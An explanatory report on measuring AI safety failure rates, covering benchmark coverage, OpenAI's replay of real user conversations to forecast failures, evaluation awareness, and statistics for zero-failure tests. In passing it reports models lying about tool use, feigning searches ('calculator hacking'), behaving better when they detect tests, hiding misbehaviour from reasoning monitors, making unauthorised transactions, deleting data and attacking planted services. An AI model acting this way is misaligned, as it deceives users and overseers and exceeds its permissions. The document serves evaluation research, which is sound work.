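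These numbers confirm that the benchmarks are much narrower than ordinary use, but they are not a good measure of how unrepresentative the benchmarks are, because ordinary queries also differ greatly from one another. Suppose users ask about 20 equally common topics, and two queries have a similarity of 0.6 if they share a topic and zero otherwise. The average similarity between random queries is then 0.03, so even a perfectly representative test set would have an average similarity of only 0.03 to the traffic. Interpreting the 0.057 requires knowing the average similarity between two ordinary queries.

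Measures of distance between whole distributions avoid this problem because they account for the variety within each collection. On two such measures, Kaur found distances of 0.014 to 0.020 between the benchmarks and the user queries, and similar distances of 0.014 to 0.022 between AdvBench and HarmBench. Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks together don't represent deployment, and that they cover a narrow and partly redundant region. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second is harder to reconcile with the distances, since the benchmarks are about as far from each other as from the user queries.

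Models can also behave differently on prompts with similar text. Kutasov and colleagues found that, in one honeypot, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. When AISI changed its instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra's malicious actions fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. Each change would barely affect a measure of text similarity. Prompts that look very different can still be related in ways that matter, as the advice chats and the honeypots were.

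Kaur acknowledges that a benchmark may differ greatly from everyday use and still resemble what real attackers send, which is what its designers intend. To check whether it does, researchers would need a large collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of no public one and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

### Statements in two system cards

OpenAI says that most of its safety results do not estimate how often Astra fails in use. It built its main set of difficult conversations around cases where existing models' responses fell short, and it warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". It gives similar warnings about its tests for users under 18 and its tests of dishonesty in coding. It also says that Astra's clean result on the ExploitGym test does not show that the model would stay within every boundary, because the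 test covers only two planted services.

OpenAI presents these results mainly as comparisons between models, but the choice of prompts affects comparisons too. The attacker models had aimed their jailbreaks at earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to do worse than Astra on the fixed set. OpenAI likewise developed the ExploitGym test after earlier models attacked the company Hugging Face while working on problems from the same benchmark. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attack on the planted services in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. The gap is good evidence that Astra improved on a known failure, but weaker evidence about failures nobody had noticed, including any new in Astra.

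A test can also differ from deployment in the instructions and safeguards around the model. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a policy telling the model when to ask for the user's approval. The policy is on by default for users. The table gives the rate of unauthorised transactions.

| Setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
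|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| With the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

Sol's rate was more than five times Astra's without the policy, but less than twice Astra's with it. The first row is more useful to someone studying the models themselves, and the second is more useful to someone choosing between them for office work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives results for agentic tasks run without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. In these tests, Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Since production safeguards can block some of the requests that the model accepts, this result alone doesn't show how often a malicious user would succeed.

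Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test is an automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic has extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, though the testing still has limits. These additions reduce the risk of missing a kind of situation entirely, but the overall failure rate is still not an estimate of deployment error, because the developer chooses the mix of scenarios.

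### The case for unrepresentative tests

The main defence of these tests is that ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous situations. Suppose a certain kind of crisis arises in one conversation out of 100,000, and a model handles 5% of them badly. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a crisis. On average, an evaluator would have to read two million conversations to find one failure. A test of 500 simulated crises would produce about 25 failures, enough to study what went wrong and to check whether a new version does better.

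Multiplying the test's 5% error rate by the share of conversations that involve a crisis gives the rate of badly handled crises across all conversations. If the system has 100 million conversations a day, about 1,000 involve a crisis, and the model handles about 50 of those badly.

Deliberate attacks are another reason to test unusual inputs. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse and share it, so a kind of input that was absent from last month's traffic may be common next month. Average performance on past traffic is then a poor guide to future performance. OpenAI therefore also measures whether a model withstands every one of several attempts. Gray Swan, which makes tools for this kind of testing, tried to hijack Astra with malicious instructions hidden in material the model read while working. Averaged over scenarios, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts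 was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

An average of 8.5% can reflect very different risks. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, each attempt would succeed about 0.6% of the time. The same average could come from a model against which attacks always succeed in about one scenario out of 12 and never in the others. An attacker who can choose the scenario would succeed much more often against the second model, so evaluators should report the worst scenarios as well as the average.

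This defence works only if the artificial situations bring out the same behaviour as real ones. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude sometimes treated a honeypot as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected a fictional AI to behave. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In the crisis example, if the model failed in 5% of simulated crises but 20% of real ones, it would fail 200 times a day, not the 50 that the simulations would suggest.

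## Estimating failure rates from replayed user conversations

A developer can test a new model on real conversations that users had with the old one, instead of on invented situations. OpenAI calls its version of this method Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the method's forecasts with the failure rates that OpenAI measured after release. OpenAI ran the study itself, and outsiders can't repeat it because the conversations are private.

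### How a replay works

Suppose a user has asked ChatGPT three questions and received three answers. To replay the third exchange, OpenAI keeps everything up to the third question, removes the old model's answer and has the new model write its own. The full procedure is:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message.
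2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has seen before, using an automated auditing system.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list of known ones, and fix a grading procedure for each. The share of replayed replies that show a given failure is the forecast of its rate in deployment.
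5. If the model goes on release, apply the same graders to real conversations with it and compare the results with the forecasts.

A random sample contains ordinary and risky requests in roughly their true proportions, so the forecast needs no reweighting. The researchers made one small adjustment by estimating the rate as $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$ for $K$ failures in $N$ replies. A failure that never occurs in 100,000 replies gets a forecast of about 0.5 per 100,000 rather than zero.

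### The conversations and the graders

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. Each forecast requires conversations with an earlier model, so these four deployments provided three tests of the method, for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

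The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing search results. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies.

The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, software that calls the models directly, the coding agent Codex, and conversations with file attachments. The rates therefore describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. For example, people may use temporary chats for sensitive subjects, and the study can't measure how often the models fail there.

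### Will a failure become more or less common?

A developer deciding whether to release a model may want to know which failures will become more common. Williams and colleagues forecast this by comparing the simulated failure rates of the old and new models. As a baseline, they made the same forecasts from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's collection of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Challenging Prompts covers only nine of the harmful-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases.

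| Comparisons | Deployment Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| The same, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

Across all 20 categories, Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 84% of the cases where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times.

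The 92% and the 54% differ because of only five comparisons. Three concern extremist content, which no model produced on Challenging Prompts, so the test could not predict a direction and the researchers counted each tie as a wrong forecast. Extremist content is also very rare in real use, at no more than 4.6 replies per 100,000. The other two concern help with violent crime, which became less common in real conversations after two releases even though the Challenging Prompts results had got worse.

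The 1.5-times threshold is a reasonable way to ignore trivial changes, but it depends on rates that the developer learns only after release. Until then, nobody knows which forecasts belong in the 92% group and which in the less accurate remainder. The last row of the table is therefore closer to the reliability a developer can expect from a new set of forecasts.

### How often will it happen?

Forecasting a rate is harder than forecasting whether it will rise or fall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Across the 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

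A high correlation between forecast and observed failure rates is easy to get because some failures are always far more common than others. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the observed rates. Assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2 gives a correlation of 0.87. Both methods have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

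The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts the model's reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

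The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which a forecast of unchanged rates would have missed. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas reusing the GPT-5.2 rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

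Williams and colleagues had planned a formal test of whether Deployment Simulation beats the assumption of unchanged rates. If the forecast is $p$ and the observed rate is $q$, the score is

$$-\left[q\ln p+(1-q)\ln(1-p)\right],$$

where lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. To calculate a p-value, the researchers considered every way of reversing which method won in each category. In about 66% of these arrangements, the simulation did at least as well as it really had ($p=0.66$), so the test provides no evidence of an overall gain.

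The test is not very sensitive, because common failures dominate the score. The simulation's large win on lying about tools and its large losses on false facts and calculator hacking account for almost all of the total. The other 17 categories nearly cancel out. The simulation would still have lost narrowly without calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the unchanged-rate forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times, compared with 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Some of this difference is built into the comparison, because the unchanged-rate forecast is always off by the amount the rate changed. The 8 wins show that the simulation can detect large changes, but they don't make it the better forecast when nobody knows which changes will be large.

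The simulation did better against Challenging Prompts, with a lower score in six of nine categories ($p=0.047$). To make this comparison, the researchers had to convert failure rates on difficult prompts into rates in ordinary use. They fitted a separate line for each category to the results of only three earlier models, so the fits are rough. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts about non-violent crime, so its forecast rate was 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4.

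### How blinded the GPT-5.4 forecasts were

The tests on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so the researchers could have known the answers while building the method. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the observed rates until 21 April.

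The team therefore made its final forecasts after release, without having seen the outcomes. The public registration proves when the team fixed its forecasts, but readers have to trust that nobody had looked at the outcomes by then.

After looking at the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in the baselines, both of which had made Deployment Simulation look better by comparison. One had worsened the Challenging Prompts forecasts. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of false facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table gives the p-values at each stage.

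| Stage | Against unchanged rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the baselines | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say readers should not treat the 0.047 as a confirmed prediction, because the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. In its shorter public account, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered" without mentioning the April revision or the corrections.

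### Changed conversations and an unfaithful environment

A forecast can be wrong because users hold different conversations with the new model, or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Write $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for GPT-5.4's failure rate when it replays conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ for its rate on conversations from its own, and $r(5.4)$ for its observed rate in use. Then

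$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}.$$

The left-hand side is the full error of the forecast. The first factor on the right measures the error due to the environment, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same in both rates. The last factor measures the effect of using older conversations.

A forecast can look accurate because two larger errors partly cancel. Suppose GPT-5.4 fails 40 times per 100,000 replies in real use, 20 times when it replays its own conversations, and 30 times when it replays GPT-5.2's. The replay environment halves the rate and the older conversations raise it by half, so the forecast of 30 is only 25% too low.

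In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The full error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replayed replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT users. They say they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking may be especially sensitive to such differences because it depends on how the model uses its browser. Changes in the conversations mattered less, probably because people used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for similar things. Such changes could matter more than the software if a release gave users many new things to do.

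Conversations also change while the same model stays in use. For the median category, failure rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than between one deployment and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may partly explain this. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods, but now think using only the most recent conversations might have been better.

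### Finding a new kind of failure

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers know of in ChatGPT conversations over this period. Their automated audit found it in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so OpenAI could have discovered it before release. This result is encouraging but limited, because it covers one fairly common failure that the researchers already knew about.

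After GPT-5.4's release, the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. Williams and colleagues conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about 3 replies per 100,000, assuming that the audit never misses a new failure that appears at least ten times in the sample.

### Whether models recognise a replay

Replayed conversations might also reduce evaluation awareness, because real users wrote the messages. To measure this, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to generate replies in both ordinary tests and replays. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from an evaluation or real use. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any discussion of how people might oversee or grade it.

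| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels it an evaluation | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

OpenAI reports that the detector labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations. On all three measures, the rate for replays was within 2.6 times the rate for real conversations.

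The detector's reasoning suggests that it mostly recognised traditional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a particular file. Replays don't have these features. The real conversations it mislabelled were often from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The detector only had to distinguish evaluations from real use, so the 5.1% doesn't rule out that a model could detect replays if given that specific task. In this experiment, GPT-5.2 also continued conversations in which it had written the earlier replies. A new model continuing an old model's conversation might detect a difference between the earlier replies and its own style.

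### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a coding agent is much harder than replaying a chat. The agent may call hundreds of tools to read files, run programs or contact other computers, and its next step depends on what the tools return. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model use the real tools, because the model could delete files or leak data during the test.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to produce the tools' responses. They gave this simulator four aids:

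- the original conversation, so that an identical tool call could get the same response as before
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services.

The researchers tested the simulator on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the real and simulated endings of a task in random order and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

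This result depends on how good the judge is. The researchers revised both the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, but a more capable judge might still find differences. In tests of later models, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, which picked the simulated ending 42% of the time for Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These tests also used different tasks and models, so the lower figures may not be due to the judge alone.

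Evaluation awareness was also higher in the later tests. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Several models had produced the original conversations, so differences between models may explain some of the gap. Still, replay doesn't always reduce evaluation awareness to the level seen in real use.

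### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its users' private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting estimates of failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent OpenAI conversations. Comparing two models' WildChat results correctly identified which would fail less often in a given category 63.9% of the time, slightly better than chance.

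*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, found that 95% of forecasts based on WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. That is accurate enough to separate very common failures from very rare ones, but too rough for most decisions about a particular failure.

WildChat was least useful for estimating the rates of failures involving tools and longer tasks. In the six categories Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to these tasks, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. This figure may exaggerate the problem because it uses raw ratios, which can be very large when a rate is close to zero. But WildChat clearly contains little such use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

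Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. In the main study, hiding the reasoning raised the average error from 2.5 times to 3.1 times for the misbehaviour categories that graders judged partly from it. This increase was not statistically significant, though Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for concealed uncertainty became about three times as large.

A public collection also lets researchers compare models from different developers. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Two very different tests can therefore rank models alike, but the study had no deployment rates from other companies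 to check either ranking against. GPT-5.4 may also favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the ranking, but both judges could share this bias.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts from replayed conversations. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecasts rates of harmful content and misbehaviour, but warns that the method is still experimental and sometimes significantly biased. The replays suggested that GPT-5.5 would state false facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI thought this might be a false alarm caused by removing personal details from the conversations, and promised to investigate. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi replied that a developer without time to investigate such a flaw should assume the worst until it has done so.

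OpenAI never fairly tested its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use because, according to the GPT-5.6 Sol system card, it had changed its method so much that the forecasts and the observed rates were no longer comparable. Such changes can have a large effect. OpenAI forecast 56 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 and later 8.6 for Sol, but with the new method it found no significant difference in harassment between the two models.

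For Sol, OpenAI forecast about the same overall rate of harmful content as for GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It compared simulated rates for both models so that any bias affecting both equally would cancel out. It also replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations to measure the error due to the environment. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misbehaviour. OpenAI called a change significant if its p-value was below 0.1, without correcting for the number of categories. With ten independent categories and no real changes, about one would pass this test by chance.

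OpenAI also replayed internal coding tasks and forecast that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, would be more common with Sol than with GPT-5.5. When employees began using Sol, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. This supports the method for coding work, although OpenAI published no exact comparison.

The replay of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained when OpenAI left out tasks where either model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness. But the monitor partly relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning. Astra's lower count could therefore partly reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

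### Limits of replay

Each replay tests a single reply, so it can miss failures that build up over many exchanges. In real use, a new model's first answer also affects what the user asks next. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments with longer simulations, but those simulations need a second model to play the user, which can introduce its own errors.

Old conversations also contain few requests for things that the old model couldn't do. If the new model can book travel and the old one couldn't, replaying last month's conversations will reveal little about how the new model handles bookings. Users may also start trusting the new model with more important tasks. Replaying the same conversations more times can't correct for either change.

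Comparing a forecast failure rate with the rate measured after release doesn't reveal the grader's mistakes, because the same grader produces both rates. Suppose 5 replies per 100,000 contain a failure, and the grader catches 80% of those failures but also flags 10 harmless replies per 100,000. The measured rate is then 14 per 100,000. If a new model halves the true rate, the measured rate falls only to 12. A forecast of 12 would look perfect after release, even though five out of six flags were false and the true rate fell by 50%, rather than the 14% measured.

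Finally, replay usually misses very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. In these experiments, OpenAI did not expect to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more conversations that are likely to go wrong and reweighting the results, but this still requires old conversations that can trigger the failure.

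## How many samples a claim about rare failures needs

The failure rate may be above zero even if an evaluator sees no failures in a test, but the evaluator can calculate how high it might be. The same arithmetic can be used beforehand to work out how many prompts the test needs.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of the prompts in some population, and an evaluator tests it on $n$ prompts drawn independently at random from that population. The model passes each prompt with probability $1-p$, so it passes all $n$ with probability $(1-p)^n$. If AdvBench's 520 prompts were drawn this way, a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass the whole benchmark with probability $0.999^{520}$, or about 59%.

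To find an upper bound, the evaluator looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Solving $(1-p)^n=0.05$ gives

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n,$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 520 prompts the 95% upper bound is 0.57%, or one failure in 174. The usual standard error is no help here, because with no failures it equals zero whatever the sample size.

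Doctors faced this problem long before AI developers did. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the classic warning that zero observed events don't imply zero risk. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons reading about operations with no complications to remember the $3/n$ rule if $n$ is above 30.

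The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance of a clean result. The largest of the eight test suites in that study has 2,100 items.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

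A test of 2,995 prompts that allows no failures also rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time. The evaluator can raise that chance to 32% by deciding in advance to allow one failure in about 4,700 prompts, or to 39% by allowing two in about 6,300. In both cases, a model at the 0.1% limit still has only a 5% chance of passing.

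These bounds apply only to failures the grader detects. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the bound of 0.57% becomes 0.72%. The bounds also apply only to the population the evaluator sampled. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), which tested a system for turning written descriptions into formal engineering models, found no failures in 604 cases. The paper puts the failure rate below about 0.5%, but only for cases drawn from the same mixture of prompts and four language models.

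Upper bounds can mislead when people use them in further calculations. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an evaluator has tested each step 520 times without a failure. Adding the ten bounds gives a failure rate of up to 5.7% for the whole task, but at that rate, 5,200 clean results would be almost impossible. If the steps fail independently, the bound for the whole task is 0.57%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining bounds compounds their pessimism. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend starting from an explicit prior belief about the rate instead of trying to be cautious at every step.

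### How far a clean result should change an opinion

Kaur measures the strength of a test result with no failures by how much more likely that result is under a low failure rate than under a high one. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 prompts without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of the higher rate falls only to 44%, because 520 prompts without a failure are likely under both rates.

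A single failure can point either way. With candidate rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure in 520 prompts raises the probability of the higher rate to 61%. With 1% and 0.5%, it lowers that probability to 13%, since a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. (Any failure still proves that the model can fail in that way.)

The number of prompts needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To justify release, a test with no failures has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate this firmly takes 915 prompts, while distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes 92,097.

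Skilled attackers may be able to supply the same evidence with less testing. Suppose a team of experts finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and in 10% of acceptable ones. If the team finds no failure in a model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine, about as much as they would after 4,400 prompts without a failure when the candidate failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. If the team also broke 90% of acceptable models, its failure to break this one would provide no evidence. The evaluator therefore needs to know the team's success rate on both kinds of model, and Kaur notes that developers almost never report the rate on a model known to be unsafe.

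### Detecting a difference between two models

Developers often want to show that a new model fails less often than the old one, which takes many more prompts than putting a limit on one model's failure rate. The power of a comparison is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. If the two models' failure rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and each model gets its own random prompts, the number of prompts per model is roughly

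$$n=(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, $z_\alpha=1.645$ and $z_\beta=0.842$. Kaur gives 3,679 prompts per model as the number needed to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. With 3,679 prompts, the old model would fail about 37 times and the new one about 18 times, and chance alone can produce a difference of several failures. Detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% would take about 37,000 prompts per model.

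Testing a model on 299 prompts without a failure is enough to support a claim that its failure rate is below 1%. AdvBench has enough prompts for that claim, but Kaur estimates that it has only a 22.6% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, the new model fails only on prompts where the old one also fails, and roughly 1,300 shared prompts are enough to detect the halving. If the two models fail on unrelated prompts, sharing prompts doesn't reduce the number needed.

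*PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, compared too few cases to establish whether its intended policy affects safety. Human raters found safety failures in 6 of 72 cases when the models followed the policy and in 1 of 72 when they ran without it. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 15.7. The study therefore does not claim that the policy harms safety. The result does not show that the policy is harmless either, because the interval includes an increase of 15 points.

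### Related prompts and the design effect

The calculations so far assume independent prompts, but benchmarks often contain families of paraphrases. If each family has $m$ prompts and the outcomes of two prompts from the same family have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the measured failure rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Each prompt shares its family with $m-1$ others, and each of those adds $\rho$ to the design effect, which is therefore $1+(m-1)\rho$. With ten paraphrases per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts give an average about as precise as $520/1.9\approx274$ independent ones would.

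A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from family to family, is a better choice than putting the effective sample size of 274 into the zero-failure formula. Kaur advises against using the formula this way because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. For 52 families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the beta-binomial model gives a bound of 0.82%. That is lower than the 1.09% from the formula with 274, but still well above the 0.57% for independent prompts. If each family always passes or fails as a whole, there are only 52 trials and the bound is 5.6%.

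The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because every outcome is the same. Results from earlier models on the same prompts may give a rough value. The evaluator can also calculate the bound for several plausible correlations.

The bound can also depend on what counts as one sample. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested whether an automated evaluator would report a signal where none existed. It found no false reports across 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-report rate. Counting the same results as 54 combinations of component and operating regime lowers the bound to 5.4%, but only if combinations that share a component are treated as independent. The study based its safety claim on the 20 components and presented the finer count as descriptive.

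The same applies to experts who attack a model interactively. Someone who tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has completed one trial. For a second trial, Kaur would have a different person start again without seeing the first person's work.

### Claude 2 and the unit of analysis

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows why a report must state the unit it counts. Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts, which according to Gizmodo included common jailbreaks found online. For four prompts, the model's response was more harmful than a standard refusal. The failure rate per prompt is therefore 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

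But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies. If "flagged" means that at least one of the five was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful replies, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. This share is closer to what users would experience with prompts like these, because they receive individual replies.

It would also have been wrong to treat the 1,640 replies as independent trials, because failures clustered on particular prompts. According to the card, one jailbreak disrupted the model in about half of the replies sampled for it.

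### Forecasting from the most failure-prone prompts

Even 300,000 prompts are few compared with the billions that a popular model receives. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, propose a way to extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment. A prompt that the model refused once may produce the unwanted behaviour on another try. The researchers call the chance that a prompt produces this behaviour its elicitation probability. Even when a test contains no failures, some prompts have a higher elicitation probability than others.

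The method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of prompts and estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each, either by generating many replies or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful reply.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, to the ten highest scores.
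4. Set $S=1/n$ and solve for the score, which gives $\psi=-(\ln n+b)/a$. Converted back to a probability, this is the forecast for the most failure-prone of $n$ deployment prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase also shrinks it by a third, to 2.67 and then 1.78, the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

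Jones and colleagues also use the line to forecast the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment, which can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

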